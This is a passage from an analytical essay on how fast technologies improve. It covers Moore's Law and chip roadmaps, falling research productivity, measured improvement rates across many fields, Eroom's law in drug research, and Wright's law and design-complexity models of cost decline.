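Chip makers nearly met even the 1991 goal of reaching 120 nanometres by 2000, which they had thought uneconomic. But SEMATECH's planning wasn't the only cause, because competition from South Korean and Taiwanese manufacturers was increasing at the same time. Flamm doubts that anyone can separate the two effects. He calculates that the move to two-year generations should have sped up the fall in the cost of a component from 30% to about 41% a year. Prices in the late 1990s fell much faster than that, by 62% a year for microprocessors. The prices of diodes and other single components, which gain little from finer lithography, went from rising by about 4% a year in the early 1990s to falling by 9% a year. Something besides the roadmap was clearly lowering prices across the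 industry, and Flamm suggests stronger competition and swings in demand.

The roadmaps had much less power to slow the industry down. The 1999 edition called for a return to three-year intervals, but chip makers introduced the 130-nanometre generation after two. Companies seem to have treated the published dates more as deadlines to beat than as a schedule to follow. New factories and research were so expensive that people in the industry repeatedly proposed a slower pace to improve profits. Nobody acted on this, because a company that slowed down alone would have lost sales to its rivals.

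Expectations can't explain how the trend began, since the doublings from 1959 to 1965 came before Moore had published anything, and they couldn't overcome physical limits. The planners of 1992 expected supply voltages to keep falling and clock speeds to keep rising along with the number of components. Line widths ran ahead of schedule for the next 12 years, but clock speeds levelled off and voltages almost stopped falling once leakage made Dennard scaling impossible. The same companies had set all these targets and had good reason to meet them, but they met only those for which engineers could still find a method.

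This suggests that the roadmaps could help suppliers finish at the same time, direct research towards the part most likely to be late, and probably shorten the wait between generations by about a year. But they couldn't create a way to make components smaller, and an industry without one would gain little from a timetable.

### Eighteen times as many researchers

Chip makers kept to the timetable partly by putting more and more people to work on it. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, found that doubling the density of chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They start from an identity:

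rate of improvement = research productivity × number of researchers

If research productivity is constant, a fixed number of researchers can keep a technology improving by the same percentage every year. If productivity falls, the number of researchers has to grow to maintain that pace.

The earlier version of the study, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), explains the method in detail. Companies report what they spend on research, not how many researchers they employ, so the economists divided this spending by the average income of men with a university degree. If such graduates earn $100,000 on average, a firm that spends $10 million counts as having 100 researchers, even if it spent part of the money on equipment. For chips, they added up the spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers. They used patents to estimate what share of research at conglomerates such as IBM and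 Samsung was on semiconductors. For the rate of improvement, they assumed a steady doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014.

The economists assume that transistor counts grow at a constant rate, so research productivity falls by a factor of 18, or 6.8% a year, to match the rise in research effort. Other ways of deciding which research to count give factors from 8 to 26. Tuomi found that actual growth was less regular, but a slowdown would make the fall in productivity larger. A more serious problem is that some of the additional researchers may have duplicated each other's work. If research output is proportional to the number of researchers raised to the power of 0.75, a value the economists test, productivity falls by a factor of about nine instead of 18.

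They found similar declines in other fields, though the measures differ. For crops, progress is the percentage growth in yield per acre. For drugs, it is the number of new drugs US regulators approve each year. For diseases, it is the years of life saved by lower death rates, and they use the number of clinical trials as a proxy for research effort.

| Field | Period | Rise in effort | Fall in research productivity |
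|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 1971–2014 | 18-fold | 18-fold |
| Corn (seed research) | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 52-fold |
| Soybeans (seed research) | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 19-fold |
| Wheat (seed research) | 1969–2009 | 6-fold | 12-fold |
| Cotton (seed research) | 1969–2009 | 11-fold | 4-fold |
| New drugs | 1970–2007 | 9-fold | 11-fold |
| Cancer (clinical trials) | 1975–2006 | 14-fold | 5-fold |
| Heart disease (clinical trials) | 1968–2011 | 24-fold | 25-fold |

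Some of these results depend heavily on what counts as research. If the effort on cancer includes all scientific publications rather than only clinical trials, productivity falls by a factor of 1.2. For cotton, including research on pesticides and other crop protection makes productivity rise instead of fall. Research productivity for new drugs recovered somewhat after 2007, leaving a fivefold decline by 2014. The figures for chips and corn are more reliable, because every version of the calculation shows a large fall.

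Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects to the word "harder" in the title "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" and questions why anyone should expect exponential growth from a constant number of researchers. Each doubling adds as many transistors as all the earlier ones combined. At a doubling every two years, chips had about three million times as many transistors in 2014 as in 1971, so the number added per researcher rose more than 160,000-fold. Bloom and colleagues anticipate this objection, and write that a more accurate title might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" Their measure, percentage growth per researcher, is the right one for judging whether Moore's Law is a norm. A technology can stay on an exponential trend while that measure falls, but only if research effort grows. To keep chips on trend, research effort had to double about every ten years.

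### Whether effort sets the rate

Christopher Magee and his colleagues at MIT seem to have found the opposite. Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, cite an earlier study by Magee's group in which technologies kept improving exponentially even when the number of patents in their field did not grow exponentially. They conclude that the exponential trend does not depend on "effort" variables such as the number of patents, which they link to research spending. They also estimated improvement rates for 1,757 technologies and found that fields with more patents did not improve much faster. This result is weaker evidence because they inferred most of the rates from citations between patents instead of measuring performance directly.

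Much of the conflict comes from treating two questions as one. Magee's group mostly asks why some technologies improve faster than others, while Bloom and colleagues ask what it takes to keep one technology improving at the same rate. The figures for chips and corn fit both answers. Research effort grew about 18-fold in chips and 23-fold in corn seed, but chips improved by 41% a year and crop yields by roughly 1.5%. Differences in the growth of effort clearly didn't cause that gap, and the nature of the technology explains it much better, as Magee's group argues.

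Researchers disagree about how research productivity changes within one technology over time. If patents measure effort well, and a field keeps its pace without an exponential rise in patents, then its research productivity isn't falling in the way that Bloom and colleagues describe. But patents are a poor measure of effort because they are a product of research. Bloom and colleagues cite older work by Zvi Griliches on the decline in the number of patents per dollar of research. A field could therefore produce the same number of patents every year while spending far more on research. A field can also improve because of research elsewhere, as when chip makers adopt a new material, and its own patents would not show that effort. Bloom and colleagues have stronger evidence for chips, because they added up actual spending.

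It still doesn't prove that chips needed all 18 times the effort. Chip companies had more money for research each year because their sales were growing, and they might have spent it whether or not the next doubling required it. Bloom and colleagues suggest that research productivity may have fallen so sharply in chips because the industry expanded its research so quickly. A test would hold spending constant and see whether progress slowed, but no leading chip maker could have tried this without risking falling behind its competitors.

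TSMC's experience suggests that heavy spending may not be enough to maintain the pace of Moore's Law. The company still invests around half its revenue, which is far larger than it was in the 1990s, yet its published plans imply that density will grow by only 6 to 7% a year until 2029.

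## How fast other technologies have improved

Few other technologies have had all the advantages of chips, but many have still improved by a fairly steady percentage each year. Researchers have measured this rate for several dozen technologies, from beer to optical fibre, and estimated it for nearly all technologies patented in the United States. They put the typical rate between 2% and 15% a year, depending on which technologies they chose and what they measured.

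### Costs of 62 technologies

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) quotes and disputes Bill Gates's 2010 remark, "Exponential improvement – that is rare," which he made while complaining that computing had spoiled people's expectations. Nagy and colleagues collected production figures and inflation-adjusted unit costs for 62 technologies, including chemicals, energy and computer hardware. They included every technology for which they could find at least ten consecutive years of both. The longest record covered 39 years.

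They mainly wanted to find out which formula predicts costs best, so they used hindcasting. They picked a past year, fitted a formula only to the data from before that year, and compared its forecasts with the costs that followed. Hindcasting can show that a formula with many adjustable parts forecasts badly even though it fits the past closely.

| Formula | What the cost depends on | How it did |
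|---|---|---|
| Wright's law | Cumulative production | Best overall |
| Wright's law, lagged | Cumulative production a year earlier | Similar to Wright's law |
| Generalized Moore's Law | Time | Close behind, slightly worse at long range |
| Goddard | Production in that year | Worst at short range |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | Cumulative and yearly production | Worse at long range |
| Nordhaus | Time and cumulative production | Fitted the past well but forecast erratically, so the team dropped it |

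Wright's law and the Generalized Moore's Law were nearly equal in forecast accuracy, because the production of almost every technology also grew exponentially, which makes the two formulas hard to tell apart. Forecast errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas. Beer, sodium, cane sugar and aluminium were among the easiest to forecast.

Forecasts were also less accurate the further ahead they were made. The team expressed each error as the logarithm of the ratio between the forecast and the actual cost, so that a forecast of twice the true cost counts the same as a forecast of half. The square root of this error grew linearly, by roughly 0.025 for each additional year ahead, whichever formula they used. For example, using data up to 2009, they forecast that electricity from household solar panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, give or take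 a factor of two, and 2 cents in 2030, give or take a factor of about five.

Farmer and Lafond list how fast the cost of each of 66 technologies changed, with most of the data from the same database. The median cost fell by about 6% a year. Only five costs fell at least as fast as Moore's Law, which is 35% a year as a continuous rate: DNA sequencing (84%), hard disks (58%), transistors (50%), DRAM (45%) and laser diodes (36%). None of the other 61 fell by more than 12% a year. Many of the 66 technologies are bulk chemicals, so the gap between 12% and 36% may be due more to the selection than to how technologies improve. Cost per unit also leaves out improvements in quality, such as a better picture on a television set.

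### Performance in 28 fields

Magee's group at MIT measured performance instead. They divided technology into domains, each a set of products that do the same job using the same body of knowledge. For each domain, they chose a measure that reflects what buyers care about, such as watts per dollar for solar panels (Benson and Magee, 2015, *Quantitative Determination of Technological Improvement from Patent Data*). They then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of performance over time. In *Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance*, Magee, Basnet and colleagues (2014) report a good fit in all 28 domains.

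*Food Productivity Trends from Hybrid Corn* (Barry, Triulzi and Magee, 2017) lists the improvement rate for each domain, and *Functional performance improvement data and patent sets for 30 technology domains* (Triulzi and Magee, 2020) gives the measures and dates behind those rates. The rates are compounded continuously, so the fastest, 65% a year, means a doubling every 13 months rather than the 17 months it would take with a 65% year-on-year gain.

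| Domain | Measure | Years of data | Rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optical transmission | Bandwidth × distance per dollar | 1988–2002 | 65% | 13 months |
| Wireless transmission | Data per second | 1970–2009 | 50% | 17 months |
| MRI scanners | Resolution and speed per dollar | 1980–2006 | 48% | 18 months |
| Processors | Transistors per chip | 1972–2006 | 36% | 23 months |
| Genome sequencing | Base pairs per dollar | 1970–2004 | 29% | 28 months |
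| Solar panels | Watts per dollar | 1968–2009 | 9.5% | 7 years |
| Batteries | Energy per kilogram | 1970–2004 | 7% | 10 years |
| Combustion engines | Power per kilogram | 1896–2002 | 5.7% | 12 years |
| Incandescent lamps | Light per dollar | 1883–1990 | 4.5% | 15 years |
| Electric motors | Power per kilogram | 1881–1993 | 3.1% | 22 years |

Eight of the 28 domains doubled at least every two years, and the median rate was about 15% a year. That is more than twice the median in Farmer and Lafond's list, for two main reasons. About a dozen of Magee's domains involve storing, processing, transmitting or capturing information, and these are mostly the fast ones. Some of the measures also multiply several improvements together. For industrial 3D printing, Magee's group multiplied printing speed by the size of object the machine can make, then divided by layer thickness, machine size and cost.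 If each of these five quantities improved by only 7.5% a year, the combined measure would improve by 37.6%, the reported rate. Buyers may want all five improvements, but a measure of cost alone would show much slower progress. The 3D printing rate is also based on just five data points.

The good fits also deserve somewhat less weight. Triulzi and Magee explain that the group kept only record-breaking products and, where a series was long enough, only those after 1976. The rate for electric motors therefore doesn't demonstrate a steady trend since 1881, even though the data begin then. A series of records also can't fall, and a technology that stops setting records adds no points to flatten the line. Nagy and colleagues, who used ordinary yearly costs, found that exponential fits ranged from very good to rather poor.

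The measured rate of improvement depends on the measure and the period as well as the technology, so the two datasets agree closely on some technologies and differ on others. Solar panels improved by 9.5% a year in one dataset and 10% in the other, and memory chips by 43% and 45%. But wind turbines improved by 9% a year in Magee's data and by 4% in Farmer and Lafond's, whose wind data cover only Danish turbines. The figures for DNA sequencing are 29% and 84%.

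### Estimates for everything with a patent

Measuring performance over decades is slow, and hardly anyone has done it in fields such as software and clinical medicine. Singh and colleagues therefore estimated rates of improvement from patents. They took 5.1 million US patents granted between 1976 and 2015 and grouped those that shared a code in both the American and the international classification systems. This produced 1,757 domains with at least 100 patents each, which together cover 97% of the patents.

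They then scored every patent for centrality, meaning how often it lies on a chain of citations that connects other patents. A central patent links many earlier inventions to many later ones. After adjusting for a patent's age and field, they put the scores on a scale from 0 to 1 and averaged them within each domain. To turn the average into an improvement rate, they used 30 domains with measured rates, namely Magee's original 28 plus hybrid corn and permanent magnets. Apart from a statistical correction, the fitted formula is

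estimated rate = e^(6.22 × average centrality − 4.97)

A domain with an average score of 0.5 would improve by about 15% a year, and each additional 0.1 multiplies the rate by 1.9.

More than 60% of domains have an estimated improvement rate below 12.5% a year, and 82.7% are below 25%. A small number of very fast domains raise the mean to 19%. Only 201 domains, or 11%, exceed the 36.5% that the researchers use as the rate for chips, while 134 are below 5%. The 20 fastest domains all involve software, and the slowest, at about 3% a year, include candles, clothes hangers and tow hitches.

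Triulzi and Magee publish measured rates for the 30 domains next to estimates from a close variant of the method. Eleven of the domains had measured rates below 10% a year, and the variant overestimated ten of them. For example, it estimated 7.7% for electric motors, where the measured rate was 3.1%, and 4.8% for hybrid corn, where the measured rate was 1.2%. If slow rates are also overestimated in the unmeasured domains, slow technologies are even more common than Singh and colleagues report.

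The estimates for software are the weakest. Software may well improve quickly, but this method can't establish how quickly. No measured domain improved faster than 65% a year, yet the formula gives 229% for the software that manages computer networks. A continuous rate of 229% means an almost tenfold improvement every year, which is hard to believe over the four decades the patents cover. For electronic computation, which the group did measure, the variant method gave 102% a year against an actual 33%. MIT News' *A comprehensive study of technological change* gives figures from the published version of the study, in which the top rate is 216%, for a different domain.

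The method can also underestimate improvement. MRI scanners improved by 48% a year, but the method's estimate was 34%, which would have left them out of the group that improved faster than chips. The count of 201 is therefore rough, but such fast improvement would be common only if the errors were very large.

Counting domains may make rapid improvement look rarer than it is in practice, because the count gives candles, with 124 patents, the same weight as semiconductor devices, with 233,828. Among the 50 domains with the most patents, 19 have estimated improvement rates above 36.5%. By these estimates, most kinds of technology improve much more slowly than chips, but inventors do a large share of their work in kinds that improve roughly as fast or faster.

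### Smil's slower list

Smil drew up his list to show that chips are a bad guide to the technologies that feed, power and transport people. His IEEE Spectrum column gives these average rates:

| Technology | Measure | Period | Change per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corn | US yield | Since 1950 | 2% |
| Steam turbogenerators | Efficiency | 20th century | About 1.5% |
| Indoor lighting | Light per watt | 1881–2014 | 2.6% |
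| New US cars | Distance per gallon | 1973–2014 | 2.5% |
| Steel | Energy used per tonne | 1950–2010 | −1.7% |

Smil concludes that innovation outside the world of microchips proceeds at rates "lower by an order of magnitude". Nagy and colleagues argue that information technology is not special, but they mean that other technologies also improve by a steady percentage, which Smil accepts. They also say that technologies such as beer and gas pipelines improve more slowly. Gates was wrong that exponential improvement is rare if "exponential" means by a steady percentage, but right if he meant improvement at the speed of computers.

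The two approaches give similar rates where they cover the same technology. Barry and colleagues estimate, from yields in patents and state field trials, that hybrid corn improved by between 1.2% and 2.4% a year, a range that includes Smil's 2%. Magee's rates of 4.5% for lamps and 5.7% for engines are about twice Smil's, but the measures differ. Smil uses light per watt and distance per gallon, which physics limits. Magee uses light per dollar, which has no such limit, and a measure of engines that improves when they become lighter, even if they use no less fuel.

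Smil's claim is still too strong for everything outside chips. He chose mature technologies that handle large amounts of material or energy. Solar panels, wind turbines, batteries and many plastics improved by 4 to 12% a year, well above his usual range of 1.5 to 3% and well below chips. Wireless transmission might count as part of the microchip world, but it is harder to include DNA sequencing.

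Compounding makes these differences very large. Over 50 years, a technology becomes 4.4 times better at 3% a year, about 20 times better at 6% (the median for Farmer and Lafond's costs), about 2,000 times better at 15% (the median for Magee's domains), and about 34 million times better at the pace of Moore's Law. A technology improving 3% a year would take 117 years to match one decade of Moore's Law and almost 590 years to match five.

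### Coal, nuclear power and drugs

Some technologies don't improve at all, at least by the usual measures. Farmer and Lafond set aside 13 of their 66 technologies because they found no statistically significant fall in cost. Several of these probably did get cheaper. The price of US corn fell by about 2% a year over 34 years, but it typically changed by 17% from one year to the next, enough to hide such a slow trend. The price of petrol hardly changed, the price of crude oil rose slightly, and the cost of nuclear electricity rose by 13% a year over 20 years of data. For several decades, expert forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by a factor of about three.

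Coal has the longest record of flat prices. Its price has moved within a factor of about three over 150 years, and after inflation it cost roughly the same in the 2010s as in 1890. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* attributes this to coal being a traded commodity. If traders could foresee that coal would be much cheaper in a few years, they would sell now, and the price would drop at once. The remaining price changes come from surprises, such as the 1973 oil embargo and buyers' fears of strikes in 1974.

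For a time, coal power plants improved more like other technologies. The cost of their electricity in the United States fell by 90% between 1902 and 1970, or about 3.3% a year. More than half of the fall came from higher efficiency. The earliest plants turned less than 3% of the energy in coal into electricity, and the average plant reached about a third by 1960. American plants then stopped improving, so a century-long average like Smil's for turbogenerators can combine decades of faster progress with decades of none. The cost of building a plant doubled between 1970 and the late 1980s, and by 2006 the electricity cost over 50% more than in 1970.

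Part of that increase paid for equipment that removes pollution from the smoke. Measured by cost per kilowatt-hour, this equipment is a step backwards, though it may benefit people living near the plant. The price of coal matters more in the long run because it sets a minimum cost that better plants can approach but not go below.

The best-known decline is in drug research. In *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency*, Scannell and colleagues (2012) found that the number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research spending had halved about every nine years since 1950, falling around 80-fold after adjusting for inflation. They called this Eroom's law, "Moore" spelled backwards. In a later essay for the OECD, Scannell puts the fall up to 2010 at roughly a hundredfold, and points out that it happened even though some of the tools of drug research improved as fast as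 chips over the same decades. DNA sequencing improved faster than chips did.

Eroom's law isn't quite comparable to Moore's Law, because Moore's Law describes a product and Eroom's law describes how much research it takes to create a new one. The corresponding figure for chips is the research effort needed to double their density, which itself doubled about every ten years in Bloom and colleagues' data. The research cost of a new drug doubled about every nine years. The chip figure is measured in researchers and the drug figure in inflation-adjusted dollars, so the match is loose, but the two rates look surprisingly similar. But each doubling of density carried over to all later chips, while each new drug only added one treatment to those already available.

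The two kinds of measure can move in opposite directions in the same industry. Singh and colleagues estimate that pharmaceuticals improve by 7.1% a year, while under Eroom's law research efficiency falls by 7.4% a year. Both could be true, since patients benefit from old drugs as well as new ones, but nobody has a long record of how well drugs work to check the first figure against.

### The technologies missing from the data

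Nordhaus raised a more general objection when Nagy and colleagues published their results. "History is written only about the victors," he says in Scientific American's *Moore's Law Found to Apply to Evolution of Technologies Beyond Transistors*. Technologies that fail in the market never enter the dataset, so the formulas may work only for those that survive. He was thinking of new energy technologies, where it is hard to tell in advance which will last.

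The way researchers built the datasets supports him. Nagy and colleagues required ten unbroken years of cost and production figures, which excludes a product that disappeared after six. To test whether their 28 domains were a biased selection, Benson and Magee split them at random into two groups of 14, ten times. The strongest links between patents and improvement rates held up in the smaller groups. This shows that the result doesn't depend on a few unusual domains, but it doesn't rule out survivorship bias, because if all 28 domains are survivors, every smaller group consists of survivors too.

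Two sources of data partly address survivorship bias. Farmer and Lafond's data include 13 technologies that did not get cheaper, such as nuclear power and crude oil, which survived for other reasons. However, Farmer and Lafond excluded these 13 when they tested their forecasts, so their results apply only to technologies already known to be improving. Patent data also help, because inventors file patents before they know whether a product will sell, so the 1,757 domains must include many failures. But the formula that converts patents into improvement rates comes from 30 technologies that lasted long enough to be measured.

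Survivorship bias is a bigger problem for the claim that steady improvement is common than for the claim that chips have improved unusually fast. Failed technologies probably tended to improve more slowly than successful ones, in which case including them would lower the typical rate and make chips look even more exceptional. There is good evidence that steady improvement is common among established technologies. For a new technology, a few years of falling prices are a much weaker guide, because many technologies that started the same way and then stalled left no record to compare it with.

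## Why some costs fall exponentially and others do not

If a cost falls by the same percentage every year, something behind it must be growing, because time alone doesn't make anything cheaper. The oldest explanation is that production grows and companies get better at making things by making more of them. Research and progress in other industries also lower costs, and economists disagree about how much each contributes. The answer matters to governments that subsidise a technology in the hope that building more of it will make it cheap.

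### Wright's law

In 1936 Theodore Wright, who later ran American aircraft production during the Second World War, published a study of what aeroplanes cost to build. For a given design, the cost per plane fell in a regular way as the factory built more of them. Wright's explanation was that workers gained experience with the process and the materials, and got better tools. Wright's law is the formula he arrived at:

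cost = B × (cumulative production)^−w

Each doubling of cumulative production, the number of units built so far, multiplies the cost of a unit by 2^−w, where w measures how steeply the cost falls. McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, give 0.8 as a typical factor, which corresponds to a w of about 0.32. With that factor, the 200th unit costs 20% less than the 100th.

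Each doubling takes more units than the last. A factory that builds 100 planes a year needs one year to go from 100 planes to 200, two more to reach 400 and another four to reach 800, so its costs fall more and more slowly. Devendra Sahal showed in 1979 what it takes to avoid this. If yearly production grows as e^(gt), cumulative production soon grows at the same rate g, because recent years account for most of the total. The cost is then proportional to

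(e^(gt))^−w = e^(−wgt)

The cost then falls exponentially, as in the Generalized Moore's Law, at a continuous rate of w × g. With w at 0.32, production that grows by 30% a year lowers the cost by about 8% a year. If production grows by only 3% a year, the cost falls by about 1% a year. Each doubling of production lowers the cost by the same percentage in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from growth in demand.

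With the same w, production would have to almost triple every year for cost to fall by 29% a year, the rate of Moore's Law. The cost of chips fell at a similar rate while the number of components sold grew by just over 60% a year, so cost fell by nearly 40% per doubling. Chips therefore had both an unusually steep curve and fast-growing demand.

Sahal's result explains why the two laws did about equally well in Nagy and colleagues' hindcasts. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) also found that they did about equally well for 51 products and technologies. Cumulative production usually grows very smoothly, because one bad year barely changes the running total. The forecasts differ clearly only when production speeds up or slows down sharply.

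### Parts that have to change together

McNerney and his colleagues built a model to explain why w differs between technologies. A product in their model has many components, each with its own cost, and changing one component also changes the cost of others that depend on it. An inventor picks a component at random and draws new random costs for it and everything it affects. The inventor keeps the change only if it lowers the total cost of that group.

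Take a component that affects nothing else and whose cost can be anything from 0 to 1. When it costs 0.1, one attempt in ten finds something cheaper, and a successful attempt halves the cost on average. At 0.05 only one attempt in twenty succeeds. Each halving therefore takes twice as many attempts as the one before, which is Wright's law with w equal to 1. If two components have to change together, both new costs need to be low at the same time. Halving the cost then makes success four times less likely, and w falls to a half. In general,

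w = 1 ÷ (γ × d)

where d is the number of components that change together and γ is the difficulty of improving a single one. The table sets γ to 1 and combines this formula with Sahal's.

| Components that change together | Fall in cost per doubling of attempts | Fall per year if attempts grow 30% a year | Fall per year if attempts grow 3% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 23% | 2.9% |
| 2 | 29% | 12% | 1.5% |
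| 3 | 21% | 8% | 1.0% |
| 6 | 11% | 4% | 0.5% |

The total number of components doesn't affect how fast a product improves in the long run, so one with millions of parts can still improve quickly if few of them depend on each other. When some parts have more connections than others, the part that is hardest to improve eventually makes up most of the cost and determines how fast the total falls. If there is only one such part, the cost falls in sudden drops separated by long flat stretches, but if many parts are equally slow to improve, it falls smoothly.

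In the model, inventors search blindly, learn nothing from earlier attempts and never rearrange the design. Costs can also fall to zero, which is impossible for a physical product. The model is therefore less useful for predicting a particular rate of improvement than for explaining why some technologies improve faster than others.

### How ideas and size affect the rate

Basnet and Magee (2016), in *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory*, add two things to this account. They propose that

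improvement rate = A × K ÷ d

Here d again stands for interactions between components. K is the growth rate of a pool of technical ideas that all industries share, and A describes how strongly performance depends on size.

The exponential comes from growth in K, the pool of ideas. Inventors combine existing ideas into new ones, which can then be combined further. In one simulation, each idea was paired with another about once per step, and a quarter of the pairings succeeded, so the pool grew by about 12% a step. A fixed stock of basic ideas eventually runs out, since ten of them allow only 1,023 combinations. Science therefore has to keep supplying new ones, and when it did so too slowly in the simulations, growth repeatedly stalled.

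This theory doesn't require production to grow, but it does require inventive effort to grow exponentially. If inventors try every idea at every step, they have to make more attempts as the pool of ideas grows. Basnet and Magee acknowledge that growth would stop if inventive effort didn't increase. That fits the history of chips, where research effort grew 18-fold. In both theories, costs fall exponentially only because an input, either production or research, grows exponentially.

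The scaling factor A helps explain why chips improved so much. When a transistor's dimensions are halved, four times as many fit into the same area and, under Dennard scaling, each switches twice as fast, for an eightfold gain. Doubling the dimensions of a blast furnace multiplies its capacity by eight and its cost by about four, because the cost depends mainly on surface area. Output per dollar therefore only doubles. Combustion engines also benefit from size, since a larger engine loses a smaller share of its heat through its walls, but this gain shrinks as engines grow.

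By these estimates, A is 3 for chips and at most about 1 for engines. Basnet and Magee estimate that chips improve about seven times as fast as engines, so scaling would explain a factor of three and interactions the remaining factor of a little over two. However, their model could not have predicted the slowdown in processors because it treats A as fixed. For processors, A fell in the mid-2000s, when smaller transistors stopped allowing much higher clock speeds.

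*Dependence of technological improvement on artifact interactions* (2016) tested the role of interactions in 27 technologies. It counted six words that often signal a conflict between parts, such as "prevent", "undesirable" and "overcome", in the 100 most-cited patents for each technology. Patents for aircraft, power transmission and flywheels had the most of these words for their length, while patents for CT and MRI scanners were among those with the fewest. Technologies with fewer such words improved faster. The correlation between the improvement rate and the inverse of the word count was 0.56, which accounts for about 31% of the variation. The count is a crude measure, because patents in different fields also differ in writing style, but the result is in the direction McNerney's model predicts.

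Basnet and Magee explain the pattern using the engineer Daniel Whitney's distinction between machines that carry power and machines that carry information. A machine passes on power efficiently only if each part matches the next, so changing one part often means changing its neighbours. High power also causes side effects, such as heat and vibration, that are large enough to need engineering of their own. Chip designers can make each circuit draw very little power from the one before it, which lets them improve one circuit without disturbing the other.

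### Solar panels, batteries and rockets

Solar panels, unlike transistors, gain nothing from being smaller. But a solar farm consists of many identical panels that barely interact, and demand for them has grown exponentially for decades. In *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026) found that the cost of the panels has fallen by 12% a year since 1990. The cost of everything else in a solar farm, including wiring, labour and permits, has fallen just as fast. Panels have stayed about the same size, so installers have been able to standardise their work.

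The cost of wind turbines has fallen by about 4% a year, but the cost of installing them hasn't fallen in almost three decades. Baumgärtner and Farmer suggest that this is because manufacturers made wind power cheaper partly by building larger turbines on taller towers, which are harder to install. This kind of interaction slows progress in McNerney's model. As turbines get cheaper, installation makes up more of the total cost, and the cost of wind power approaches a floor of about $35 per megawatt-hour.

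The cost of solar power in 2050 depends on which law holds. Baumgärtner and Farmer forecast about $8 per megawatt-hour if the cost keeps falling at a steady rate, as under the Generalized Moore's Law. But at current growth rates, solar and wind would supply all useful energy by around 2036, so their growth has to slow before then. Under Wright's law, slower growth would also slow the fall in cost, and Baumgärtner and Farmer estimate $12 to $15 per megawatt-hour.

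Batteries don't benefit from shrinking either, so they store more energy per kilogram only if engineers find better materials. Those materials also affect one another, and engineers have to deal with side effects such as corroding electrodes. This helps explain why energy per kilogram improved by only about 7% a year in Magee's data. Cost can fall faster than 7% a year as factories gain experience.

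Rockets are among the hardest cases for these models. They handle enormous power, and the weight of each part affects the others. A heavier engine needs more fuel, which needs a larger tank, and lifting both takes more thrust. Reusing a booster can still lower the cost of a launch considerably, but this requires changing the design. Wright studied repeated production of the same design, so his results don't reliably predict when such changes will come.

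Berleant, Kodali and colleagues (2021), in *Moore's law, Wright's law and the Countdown to Exponential Space*, looked for exponential progress in how long spacecraft last. Lifespans doubled about every 7 years over the whole space age, but only every 17 years on NASA-led missions since the early 1990s. Wright's law and an exponential trend fitted the full record almost equally well. The early progress is partly an artefact of dating each craft by when it stopped working. The record begins in 1959, so a craft that failed in 1965 could not have lasted more than about six years, however well built it was.

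### Whether production causes the fall in cost

Wright's law fits many products, but that doesn't prove that producing more of them makes them cheaper. Lower prices also attract buyers, so falling costs can cause production to grow. Nordhaus (2014) warns in *The Perils of the Learning Model for Modeling Endogenous Technological Change* that learning curves combine this effect with real learning and with progress from outside the industry.

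Suppose a factory learns nothing from production, and its costs fall by 5% a year only because its suppliers improve. Rising incomes and the lower price together increase production by 10% a year. Production then doubles about every seven years, and costs fall by about 31% in that time. A graph of cost against cumulative production would fit Wright's law perfectly, with a 31% fall per doubling, even though none of the fall came from learning.

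Statisticians would normally separate the two causes by including both time and cumulative production in the same equation. This rarely works, because when production grows exponentially, the logarithm of cumulative production rises almost linearly with time. Researchers then can't tell from the data which of the two is responsible, and small changes to the method give very different answers.

Data from the Second World War help get around the problem because military needs, rather than prices, determined most of the demand for weapons, and production rose steeply and then fell. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, collected 152 monthly records of labour productivity, cost data on more than 500 military products and indices of contract prices. For example, monthly production of Ford's M-20 armoured car reached 400 in September 1943 and had dropped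 sharply by the following spring, but the hours of work per car kept falling along the line that Wright's law predicts.

Across all the data, experience and a general time trend each explained about half of the fall in costs. This is good evidence that production lowers costs, and that a simple learning curve can overstate the effect about twofold. The split varied widely between products. The data also don't show what "experience" consists of, since research and investment may also increase with production. An earlier study of Boeing's B-17 bomber by Kazuhiro Mishina found that productivity stopped growing when production was scaled back, which would suggest that productivity gains came from the pace of production rather than accumulated experience. Lafond and his colleagues did not find this pattern in their larger dataset.

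Some technologies improve before anyone sells them. *Rapid improvements with no commercial production* (Funk and Magee, 2015) describes 13 of these, in which research led to large gains through new materials, new processes and smaller features. Funk later wrote in *What Does Innovation Today Tell Us About the US Economy Tomorrow?* (Issues in Science and Technology) that new materials were behind most of the rapid improvements. Commercial production can't have caused gains that came before it. McNerney's model can accommodate these cases because it counts attempts at improvement, which can happen in a laboratory or a factory. But if attempts drive improvement, production lowers costs only by leading to more attempts.

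The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Moore's Law Doesn't Apply to Clean Technologies*, written for the law's fiftieth anniversary, argues that solar panels and batteries are fundamentally different from chips. Transistors work better when they are smaller, whereas a solar panel of a given size produces only about twice as much power as one made half a century earlier. Panel prices fell because of automation, cheaper materials and larger factories, so their cost depends on production, while progress in chips depends on time. The article also predicts that cheaper panels will matter little, because a rooftop system costs over four times as much as its panels.

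The article is right about the physics, and its point about performance explains why cheap solar power hasn't produced a change like the one from mainframes to phones. Its prediction about installation costs has held up less well, at least worldwide. Baumgärtner and Farmer found that those costs fell as fast as the cost of panels. The article also draws too sharp a contrast between time and production. Its evidence is a report that transistors kept shrinking quickly after chip production levelled off around the end of the 1990s. But each chip held more transistors every year, so the number of transistors produced could keep growing exponentially even if the number of chips didn't. Whether chips departed from Wright's law therefore depends on whether one counts chips or transistors.

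### What building more can achieve

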